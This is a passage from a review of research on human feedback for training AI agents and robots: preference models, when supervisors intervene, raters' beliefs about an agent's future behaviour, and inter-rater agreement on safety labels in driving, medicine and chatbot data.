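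They also tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the shared goal from either rater's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues used in the delivery game, which had a much larger grid. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place.

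The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about when an algorithm with unlimited comparisons is guaranteed to recover the rater's goals.

| How the rater chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs about the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
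| By regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

In this comparison, assuming that raters judge by the bootstrapped return is never worse than making either of the other two assumptions, but it doesn't help when raters judge by regret and misunderstand the world. This is a realistic worry, because people in the delivery game gave some weight to the starting position, which the regret model takes into account, unlike the bootstrapped return. A reviewer who overestimates a truck's brakes might blame the driver for failing to make an impossible stop, and an algorithm could learn the wrong goal from that reviewer's choices under any of the three assumptions.

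Knox and colleagues had already tried a version of the bootstrapped return on the delivery choices, using the correct value of each end state. That version never produced nearly perfect driving more often than the regret model did. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the start of the clip but did not test it.

### Expecting the agent to carry on as before

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes its model of raters as lying between partial return and regret. In this model, the rater adds up the rewards in the clip and estimates, with limited error, how well the agent will do afterwards if it keeps following its current policy. Raters don't need to know the best possible behaviour, because they can extrapolate from what they are watching. The bootstrapped return allows any expectation about the future, whereas this model ties that expectation to the agent's actual behaviour.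 The SP3O algorithm trains an agent directly from raters' choices between clips, without first learning a reward function.

Assmus and colleagues use the model to study how long clips should be. Raters have to guess less about the future when clips are longer, but they can watch fewer clips in the same time. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a mistake about the future keeps 96% of its weight after a 5-step clip and 61% after a 50-step clip. With the same total viewing time, the part of their error bound that depends on the number of clips is about 3.2 times as large for the 50-step clips.

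In simulations of a running robot, the best clip length increased with the total viewing time, as Assmus and colleagues had predicted. But the rater was a program that based its estimate of the future on what the robot did next in the recording. Human raters have to guess what happens next, and they may also lose track of what happened in a long clip.

Another option is to compare whole runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this, partly to avoid errors from assuming the wrong model of raters. If two runs start in the same place, both reach an end, and involve no chance, then partial return and regret rank them the same way. The bootstrapped return does too, as long as the rater expects no further reward after the end. But Assmus and colleagues point out that people would struggle to compare drives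 that last for hours.

### From comparisons to yes-or-no labels

A rater who labels a single clip compares it with a personal standard instead of another clip. The logistic formula can be adapted to this:

P(rater says "unsafe") = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − score))

Here c is the score at which the rater is equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", and a stricter rater has a higher c. The score could again be the partial return, the negated regret, or the bootstrapped return.

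Each of the four meanings of "unsafe" corresponds roughly to a different part of these scores. Present harm is a large negative reward inside the clip. Unavoidable harm is a very low V*(end), and expected harm is a low V(end) under the assumed policy. A breach of care resembles high regret, although the law usually compares people with a competent driver or doctor rather than a perfect one.

A single frame contains no moves, so its partial return is zero. It starts and ends in the same state, so its regret, V*(s) − V*(s), is also zero. Only the bootstrapped return can differ between frames, because it includes V(s). If a rater calls one frame safe and another unsafe when neither shows any harm yet, the rater must be using something outside the frames, such as an expectation about what happens next or a guess about what came before.

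A single yes-or-no label is harder to interpret than a comparison. When one rater compares two clips, the rater's strictness affects both equally and cancels out, as does the value of any starting or ending state the clips share. A yes-or-no label depends on both. Suppose a clip shows a robot taking a cliff path and ends with the robot at the edge. A rater who calls it unsafe may expect the robot to fall, think that robots should never use the cliff path, or simply be strict. Showing the same rater a second clip, in which the robot reaches the same edge by an inland route, would help separate these explanations. If the rater calls both clips unsafe, the choice of path is probably not the reason.

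None of these researchers tested their models on yes-or-no safety labels. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that the bootstrapped return could also describe how people rate single clips, but leave this to future work. They cite Gong and Zhang, who showed that an algorithm can learn the wrong goal from such ratings if it ignores the rater's mistaken beliefs. Other models add the rater's beliefs about what the agent can do.

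The delivery game is the only experiment described here that used human choices to test how people compare clips. The van always moved where its driver sent it, so participants never had to decide whether a bad result came from a bad decision or bad luck. They also knew the dollar value of everything in the game, from a coin to a sheep. A safety rater usually has no list of values, and two raters who expect the same future may still disagree about how bad it would be.

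## Whose future behaviour does the rater assume?

In the braking example, a frame was safe if the rater pictured an automated controller driving and unsafe if the rater pictured an ordinary driver. To look for this kind of assumption in real judgements, some researchers record when people take control from a robot, and others change what raters believe about an agent before asking for their opinion.

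### Stepping in while the robot is still safe

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, studied people who watch several robots at once and step in when one seems about to hit something. Their starting point is an idealised supervisor, an imaginary person who steps in exactly when a robot leaves a mental safe set. A safe set contains the states from which the robot can still avoid every obstacle. Engineers can compute the true one from the value function V(s) described earlier. The idealised supervisor does the same calculation, but with a personal and possibly mistaken model of how the robot moves, and steps in when

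V_S(s) ≤ μ

Here V_S is the value function under the supervisor's own model, and μ is an extra margin for comfort. A supervisor who thinks the robot turns slowly will step in early, because a slow-turning robot has to start its turn further from the obstacle. People don't always step in at the same value, so the model of the supervisor adds random noise to that value.

Nobody can observe V_S directly, so McPherson and colleagues estimated it from the points where people intervened. They computed a library of candidate value functions, each for a robot with a different maximum turning rate. For each candidate, they took the values at the intervention points and used their mean as μ and their variance as the noise variance. They then used maximum likelihood to choose the candidate that made the observed interventions most probable. With bell-shaped noise, this is the candidate whose values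 at the intervention points vary least. Suppose someone intervenes at three different distances as robots approach from three angles. If a slow-turning model gives all three points a value of about 1, while a fast-turning model gives them 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the person probably pictures a slow-turning robot.

Twelve people each drove a simulated robot for a minute to learn how it handled, then watched robots head towards obstacles and chose where to step in to prevent a crash. The results cover 11 of them and 440 interventions. In 397 of these interventions (90%), the robot was still in the true safe set and could have turned away by itself.

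That share may be somewhat too high, because McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted safe set was less cautious than the true one. A person who needs time to react also has good reason to act before the last possible moment. Still, these supervisors were clearly not waiting for a doomed state before they acted.

In the last part of the experiment, teams of robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had a one in five chance of failing to notice an obstacle, and the participants had to infer from its movement whether it had noticed. They lost points for removing an obstacle and twice as many for a crash. A removal counted as unnecessary if every robot nearby had noticed the obstacle and would have avoided it.

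Each participant supervised three teams of robots. The standard robots turned at the edge of the true safe set. The learned robots turned at the boundary fitted to that participant's earlier interventions, and the conservative robots treated each obstacle as twice its real size.

| Robots | Earlier interventions inside the robots' safe set | Unnecessary removals per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 12.54 |
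| Learned | 220 of 440 | 7.31 |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 4.68 |

People's earlier interventions predicted these results fairly well. If unnecessary removals had fallen in proportion to the middle column, the learned robots would have caused 55% as many unnecessary removals as the standard robots, and the conservative robots 29% as many. The actual figures were 58% and 37%.

But fitting a safe set to each person did not work better than using the conservative one. The conservative robots had the lowest average, though the difference between them and the learned robots was not statistically significant. Participants also showed no clear preference for the learned robots over the conservative ones, and their trust in the learned robots was not significantly higher than in the standard ones. This may be partly because three of the 11 fitted sets closely resembled the conservative one. The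 experiment is good evidence that people intervene according to their own idea of what is safe, but weaker evidence that a mistaken turning rate explains that idea.

### What a machine can do and what it will do

The idealised supervisor may misjudge how sharply a robot can turn, but always assumes that it will turn in time if it can. The participants had good reason to doubt this, since some robots hadn't detected the obstacle. A rater judging a scene therefore makes two assumptions, one about the robot's physical limits and one about its policy, and a single label doesn't distinguish between them.

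In the braking example, a rater who calls the scene unsafe at any distance under 31.1 m may be assuming that the driver takes a second to react. The rater might instead be assuming an instant reaction and brakes that slow the car by only 3.6 m/s² rather than 7, which gives the same stopping distance. Showing the rater a faster car would help distinguish the two assumptions, because doubling the speed doubles the distance covered before the driver reacts but quadruples the braking distance. At 30 m/s, double the original speed, the driver who reacts late needs about 94 m to stop, and the car with weak brakes needs about 124 m.

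Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put the expected behaviour directly into their model of when people take over from a robot:

P(step in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − average value of the actions the person expects from the robot − c)

The function Φ converts the difference into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. The owner will probably step in, because the robot may hit the jar and break it. If the jar is plastic, the owner may expect the same movement and let it happen. The 2018 model in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* similarly predicts that when a robot clears a table, people who distrust it will move the wine glass themselves.

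Ten people tested Korkmaz and Bıyık's model by supervising a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole. To learn what the robot could do, each person first watched it make three attempts. People took over only 30–40% of the time, but the model still predicted when they would step in better than always guessing that they wouldn't. It also did better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions. But the model assumes that people have an accurate idea of the robot's policy, so it can't show what happens when they are wrong. It is also based only on the current moment, though Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

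Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found signs of exactly this kind of waiting. Eight people supervised a simulated robot in three object-handling tasks, for 24 runs in all. The researchers trained a separate policy for each task to estimate how good each state and action was. When people stepped in, the robot's latest action compared about as well with the best available one as it did when they left the robot alone. What differed was its recent progress, measured as

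V*(current state) − V*(state k steps earlier)

People tended to take over after V* had levelled off or fallen, so this difference was close to zero or negative. They could therefore intervene at a frame after ten seconds of fumbling but not at the same frame after ten seconds of steady work.

This is a problem for any theory in which a person reacts only to the present moment, but it is compatible with an assumed policy. Someone who has watched a gripper miss a block three times has good reason to expect a fourth miss. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected, so the interventions could also reflect impatience. Their participants were also helping a robot finish its work, whereas a supervisor who sees a car drifting towards a cliff can't safely wait for a plateau.

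### Beliefs about the agent in a preference formula

The regret model described earlier assumes that raters compare each action with the best possible behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the best policy with the one the rater believes the agent will follow after training. In their belief-based preference model, a clip's score is

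score = sum over the moves of [Q(s, a; π) − V(s; π)]

where π is the assumed policy. V(s; π) is the total reward the rater expects if the agent follows π from state s, and Q(s, a; π) is the total if it first takes action a. The usual logistic formula then gives the probability of each choice.

If every move has a certain result and later rewards count fully, most of the terms cancel:

score = rewards in the clip + V(end; π) − V(start; π)

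This is the bootstrapped return from Marklund and Van Roy, minus a term for where the clip starts. When two clips start in the same place, that term cancels and the two models predict the same choices.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate their model with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. A rater who watches clips of both drives going well, and who expects perfect driving, will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that preference learns to take the cliff road, but it may steer a little less precisely than the car in the clip, or make a mistake further along, and go over the edge. The rater should have preferred the long road for a car like this.

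A smaller example involves no luck. An agent can take a safe option worth nothing, or a risky one that lets it choose between a winning move and a losing move. The rater doesn't know which move the agent will choose. A rater who expects the winning move will prefer the risky option, but if the trained agent picks the losing move more than half the time, that preference makes it worse off. A rater who is too pessimistic teaches the agent to avoid a risk it would have handled well.

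### What a wrong assumption can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Suppose a rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ. If J is the average total reward the agent earns after training, then

J(with the rater's belief) ≥ J(with the ideal belief) − δ/(1 − γ)

The discount factor γ sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. The agent's loss is at most what it would be from losing δ at every step forever. With γ = 0.99 and an error δ of 1 point, the agent loses at most 100 points.

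The real loss is usually much smaller, because the limit allows for an agent that spends all its time in the misjudged state. Multiplying the limit by the share of time the agent actually spends there gives a tighter one, so if that share is 2%, the loss is at most 2 points. Wrong beliefs about everyday situations therefore tend to cause larger losses than wrong beliefs about rare ones, unless the errors about rare situations are much larger, as they may be for crashes.

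The proof applies to a simple kind of training in which raters compare single moves and always choose according to their beliefs, and the agent stores a separate decision for each state and follows every preference. In a neural network, a rater's mistaken belief about one state can also change behaviour in others. The ideal belief must also be accurate about the agent's rewards, not just lead to the right choices. If it made every value a thousand times too small, the choices would be the same, but a tiny error could then reverse them and lose the agent far more reward than the formula allows.

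Dandekar and colleagues simulated a clumsy agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent made a random move some fixed share of the time, however well it was trained. A program played the rater and chose between clips by assuming a rate of random moves, which sometimes differed from the agent's actual rate. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
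|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief about how often the agent moved at random gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent made 30% or 50% random moves, a rater who expected none taught it to walk close to the cliffs, where it often fell. But when the agent made 10% random moves, a rater who expected none got a better result (3.11) than one who expected 10% (1.47). A belief further from the truth was also not always worse. When the agent made 50% random moves, assuming 10% gave a worse result than assuming none.

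On this grid, pessimism did more harm than optimism. Assuming 30% random moves for a flawless agent lowered the score by about 6.2 points, while assuming no random moves for an agent that made 30% lowered it by about 0.4. A cautious assumption is therefore not automatically a safe choice for training. The balance would change if the penalty for falling off the cliff were larger, so the table doesn't show that raters should generally err towards optimism.

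### Showing raters a crash first

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their choices. They had 259 people compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. The car drove legally in every clip. In each pair, it covered the same route for the same length of time, but drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the faster car overtook a slow car and the more cautious one stayed behind it.

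Before the comparisons, one group watched the car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake successfully. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw no such video. Neither clip in a pair showed any harm, so to choose the safer one, raters had to think about what might have gone wrong or what would happen next.

People who had seen the crash video favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the crash lowered people's confidence in the car, the good drive raised it, or both.

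The result also rests on a heavily filtered set of answers. Dandekar and colleagues kept only people who strongly preferred good driving in two test pairs and were extremely confident about it. One pair compared a normal drive with a crash into a guard rail, and the other compared a normal drive with running a red light. That left 146 people, and they dropped eight at random to get three groups of 46. They then used only the answers these people gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged them for each person.

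They defend the confidence filter by arguing that unsure answers in online surveys often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. That is a fair concern, especially when each question requires watching two videos. They also point out that their statistical tests were strict, but strict tests do not solve the main problem with the filter, which is that the videos could have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences.

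Suppose two people make the same choices across fifteen pairs of clips, picking the cautious clip in eight and the faster one in seven. One has just seen a crash and feels extremely sure only about the eight cautious choices. The other has seen a good drive and feels extremely sure only about the seven fast ones. If only the extremely sure answers are kept, the two people look like complete opposites. An analysis of all the answers would show how much of the difference comes from this filtering.

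Some separate evidence suggests that the videos changed beliefs about the car. Right after watching, people wrote down which skills the car still needed to learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated how safe each answer made it sound. Ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. But people may have been listing faults they had just seen, and a crash could also make them more nervous about driving in general. Showing a third group a crash by a different car would help separate distrust of this car from general nervousness.

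### Judging an agent against its own past

Earlier work found that people's feedback depends on how the learner has behaved so far. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long way round, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

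The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so people in all three groups rated the same first step. They used a scale from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The average was 9.8 for a dog that had been bad, −18.3 for one that had been alright and −10.8 for one that had been good. The average for the bad dog differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

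MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage measured against the learner's current policy rather than the best one. On this account, a teacher praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticises it once the learner can do better. Their training method, COACH, treats feedback this way, and they used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents in the video game Minecraft.

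The dog experiment only partly fits that account. An alright dog that takes the alright route is doing neither better nor worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero. But people gave it the harshest average rating. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its own past and partly by the task they had been told to teach, and perhaps lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

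A poor record can thus affect a rating in opposite ways. Doubts about the car in the driving study made people more wary of a manoeuvre that could go wrong, while a history of bad behaviour in the dog experiment made the same step look better. The formula from Dandekar and colleagues allows for both effects because the assumed policy appears in it twice, in the forecast of what follows and in the baseline that the forecast is measured against.

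When a rater compares clips that start in the same place, the result depends only on the rater's forecast of what happens next, but a label for a single clip also depends on the baseline the rater judges it against. For example, an AI agent that usually deletes files without asking might make a partial backup first today. A rater who knows its habits may label the step safe because it is clearly better than what the agent usually does, or unsafe because an agent with those habits has probably backed up the wrong files.

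### Which policy should raters assume?

The right assumption depends on what the label is for. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a robot should assume the robot will behave as it does today, faults included. A reviewer judging whether a driver took proper care should compare the driver with a competent one, whatever this driver tends to do.

Choosing which future behaviour to assume is harder for training labels, because they will shape an agent that doesn't exist yet. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally hold whatever beliefs would lead to the best agent that training can produce from the available clips. The labels should keep that agent away from the cliff if it will still be clumsy, and train it to take the short road if it will be skilled. But raters can't know in advance what this agent will be like, because it depends on the labels they are about to give. Dandekar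 and colleagues present the ideal as a theoretical reference point and do not suggest computing it.

Raters are right to assume the best possible behaviour in one special case, when they give unlimited error-free preferences and the agent can learn and carry out any policy. This is also a simple instruction to give them. However, people may not know what the best behaviour is. When Teegavarapu and colleagues compared people's corrections with what the robot eventually learned to do in the same states, the robot's own actions scored at least as well. Often the person and the robot were solving the task differently, for instance by grasping an object from opposite sides. Two raters told to imagine perfect performance may picture different performances, and disagree about whether a robot reaching from the left has made a mistake.

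Dandekar and colleagues advise telling raters about the agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. Raters then assume the behaviour of the present agent rather than the future one, and the present agent is usually worse. Labels from early in training may therefore be too cautious, which was the more harmful mistake in their grid simulation. Showing raters new clips doesn't correct the labels they have already given. If a rater marks the frame 20 m from the truck as unsafe because the car takes a second to start braking, and a later version takes 0.2 s, the label is out of date.

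A company can also influence raters' answers by changing what they believe. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the clips are representative of the agent's actual behaviour. A company that hid the agent's failures could lead its raters to approve of riskier driving.

Representative clips may still mislead raters about rare accidents. If a car crashes on one drive in a thousand, five randomly chosen drives will include no crash 99.5% of the time, and the rater will learn nothing about the most serious danger. Deliberately adding a crash would make the car look far worse than it is. Raters would need the accident rate as well as the clips, but Dandekar and colleagues caution that telling people about an agent's limits works only if they can understand the information.

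## Why do experts disagree about the risk in the same case?

Experts can disagree widely about a risk even when they all have the same information and none of them knows the outcome. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls unwanted variation between judgements of the same problem "noise". It reports a study of an insurance company in which underwriters, the staff who price risks, separately set premiums for the same five fictional customers. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* puts the median difference between two underwriters at 55% of their average quote, so if two quotes averaged $1,000, one might be $725 and the other $1,275. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. Asked how much variation they would expect among experts, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10%.

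Underwriters share a common unit, the dollar, but safety raters may interpret "unsafe" differently or picture different drivers. Some of the apparent noise in their labels could therefore come from raters answering different questions.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases that two raters label the same way. It can be misleading when nearly all the cases are safe, because two raters who seldom say "unsafe" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

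kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 clips.

| | Few clips unsafe | Half the clips unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "unsafe" | 1 | 45 |
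| Only the first rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater does | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "safe" | 89 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

When few clips are unsafe, each rater flags six out of 100. Between them they flag 11 clips, and both flag only one of these, so they agree on 90% of all the clips. Two people who each flagged six clips at random would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7% on average, so the raters do barely better than chance.

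Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", as listed in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), a study of software repairs. But kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters, so values from different data sets are hard to compare. Kappa is also undefined when raters agree on every item and use only one label, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This happened in one check in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that pass requests on to AI models.

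Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales.

### Strictness, weighting and changes from day to day

*Noise* divides disagreement between raters into three parts. Some raters are stricter overall, which the book calls level noise. Raters also weigh cases differently, so that one worries most about speed and another about pedestrians, and they rank the same clips in a different order. This is stable pattern noise. Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's judgements from day to day, for instance because of mood or tiredness. A rating is then the sum of four terms:

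rating = average rating of the case + this rater's strictness + this rater's reaction to this case + variation on the day

Differences in strictness are easy to find by comparing how often each rater uses a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7% of items as stigmatizing, while a newcomer marked 66.7%. Exact agreement in that round fell to 39%. A rater who flags 66.7% of a set and one who flags 30.0% must disagree on at least 36.7% of the items, even if they rank them all in the same order.

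To separate a rater's lasting reaction to a case from variation on the day, researchers need the same person to judge the same case twice. Few studies of safety ratings do this, and the nearest evidence concerns other kinds of judgement:

- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity (alpha 0.37), but every repeated rating was within one point of the same person's first.
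- In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated how subjective 250 texts were, then rated them again later. Their second ratings correlated only 0.42 and 0.58 with their own first ratings, but 0.68 with each other's.
- Members of the research team behind *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) labelled toxic text, and on average each gave matching labels to similar samples 86–91% of the time.

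How much safety raters' judgments change from day to day is largely unknown. *Noise* tentatively suggests that occasion noise is the smallest part of the total noise in most fields and stable pattern noise the largest.

Raters who answer different questions would add to the first two parts. Someone who calls a scene unsafe whenever harm is possible will look stricter than someone who does so only when harm is likely. Someone who always pictures a slow human driver will rate scenes differently from someone who pictures an automated controller, mainly when reaction time matters. In the statistics, both differences would look like disagreement about the same risk.

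### Doctors judging other doctors' care

In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, Posner and colleagues (1996) had 30 anaesthesiologists review 103 malpractice claims, with two independently judging each claim. In the earlier experiment, reviewers judged care more harshly when the injury was severe. Here both reviewers of a claim read about the same injury, yet they agreed about the care in only 62% of claims, with a kappa of 0.37. They had no written criteria, so each relied on a personal standard of appropriate care.

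*Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reported a more hopeful result. Forty-two anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 mishaps using a standardized process. They agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap (P < 0.0001). Their experience and type of practice did not seem to affect how well they agreed.

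The two results conflict less than they appear to. A small P value means chance alone is unlikely to explain the agreement, but with this many reviewers, even slight agreement could produce a small P value. The kappa of 0.37 was also well above chance. The standardized review may have helped the 1988 group, but the P value can't show by how much.

Physicians probably agree more when their profession has settled what good care is. *Profiling quality of care* found that a single physician's rating of a patient's care was moderately reliable for hypertension and diabetes, where the evidence about treatment is strong. It advised more caution with ratings for chronic lung disease and short, acute illnesses, where the evidence is weaker.

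### Overall ratings that did not follow the experts' own estimates

Carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, can prevent a stroke but can also cause one. In an earlier project, a panel of experts had rated how appropriate the operation was for various kinds of patient. For *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) asked eight physicians from that panel to consider 45 of these kinds of patient. For each, the physicians estimated the chance of important outcomes, such as a stroke within a year, with and without the operation. McClellan and Brook then calculated how appropriate the operation would be if those estimates were right.

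If the physicians' overall ratings reflected how much they expected the operation to help, the two rankings should have been similar. McClellan and Brook measured how closely the two rankings matched for each physician, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.45, and only two of the eight were significantly positive. Differences in strictness between physicians can't explain the mismatch, because each correlation compares one physician's own two rankings.

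For common kinds of patient, the physicians' estimates of who would do better or worse matched the observed stroke rates very well. But they expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without surgery. The clinical details also affected their overall ratings much more consistently than they affected their estimates. A physician might therefore call surgery appropriate because the patient is very ill, or because surgeons usually operate in such cases, without expecting it to help much.

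Errors in the physicians' estimates could also have weakened the correlations, even if every physician had been thinking only about the benefit of surgery. That benefit is the difference between two estimated risks, so small errors can change how patients rank. Suppose a physician puts the risk of a stroke at 12% without surgery and 8% with it for one patient, and at 20% and 17% for another. By these estimates, surgery helps the first patient more, by four percentage points against three, but an error of two points in any one of the four numbers could reverse the order.

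### Does agreement rise when the question is specified?

If raters disagree because they are answering different questions, telling them which question to answer should make them agree more. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested this with hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

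| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa rose because people with detailed guidelines agreed much more often on which posts were hateful, not because they flagged a different number of posts. The table implies that the agreement expected by chance was roughly 67–71% in every group. Since detailed guidelines improved agreement so much, carelessness cannot explain most of the disagreement in the other groups. A short definition made no difference to agreement, and people who received one disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their personal view. A form that defines "unsafe" in a single sentence may therefore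 do little to make raters agree.

The experiment doesn't show that the first group misunderstood each other, because detailed guidelines can settle what a question means, but they also tell raters which values to apply. Two people with opposite views on hate speech can both follow a rule that one of them dislikes. Röttger and colleagues recommend such guidelines when a company wants to enforce a single policy, and leaving the question open when researchers want to know what people believe.

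The same doubt applies to structured scales in medicine. In Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, two physicians and four pharmacists judged whether a drug had caused each of 63 suspected reactions. They first used the conventional categories of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, and pairs of raters agreed on 38–63% of the cases (kappa 0.21–0.40). Six weeks later they assessed the cases again with a scale that gave points for answers to specific questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug. Agreement rose to 83–92% (kappa 0.69–0.86). But the scale also fixed how much each answer counted, so it would have reduced disagreement even among raters who already understood the question the same way.

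Reviews of the quality of hospital care show a similar tendency. Across 26 papers in which two or three people judged care from patients' notes, average kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, and they were higher when reviewers used explicit criteria.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that it matters which question raters are asked. The researchers wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some people read a rule and said whether a picture or comment broke it. Others never saw the rule and said only whether each of the three features it prohibited was present. The researchers then applied the rule to these answers. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 judgements of each kind.

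In all four settings, asking people about the features led to more recorded violations than asking them directly whether the rule was broken. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Telling people what the features were for, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces, did not remove the gap. In 11 of 12 cases, people who judged the rule directly were also less likely to report the features. Raters might likewise say that a car is close to the one in front but hesitate to say that it is breaking a rule against following too closely. The reviewers of hospital deaths described earlier also gave very different answers when asked "could better care have prevented this?" than when asked about the patient's chances.

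Specialists can disagree about risk even when they follow the same written rules. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second radiologist labelled 865 possible answers to medical questions, using the same definitions as the first. The two agreed on 79.4% of the labels for "unsafe" but only 59.8% for "high-risk". If each had marked half the answers as high-risk at random, they would have agreed on about 50%.

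*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) suggests that a better definition can fix disagreement caused by a vague criterion, but that raters may also disagree because several clear criteria support different answers and the form allows only one. Clearer wording may not help in cases like the driver who runs a red light at an empty junction.

### What raters of chatbot conversations were judging

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations with many more raters per conversation than the three to five in most safety data sets. One set contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 American raters judged all 350, and the researchers removed 19 of the raters for poor work.

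The form had 16 safety questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation counted as unsafe. Two raters could therefore both label it unsafe for different reasons, and raw agreement would not show this. About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the ordinary raters' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority label was "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

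Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind individual raters' labels. They described each conversation by features such as "the model changes the subject", then used a computer program to find simple rules that reproduced each rater's labels. Comparing these with rules fitted to the expert labels revealed several patterns:

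- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. Their task was to judge the reply.
- Some considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

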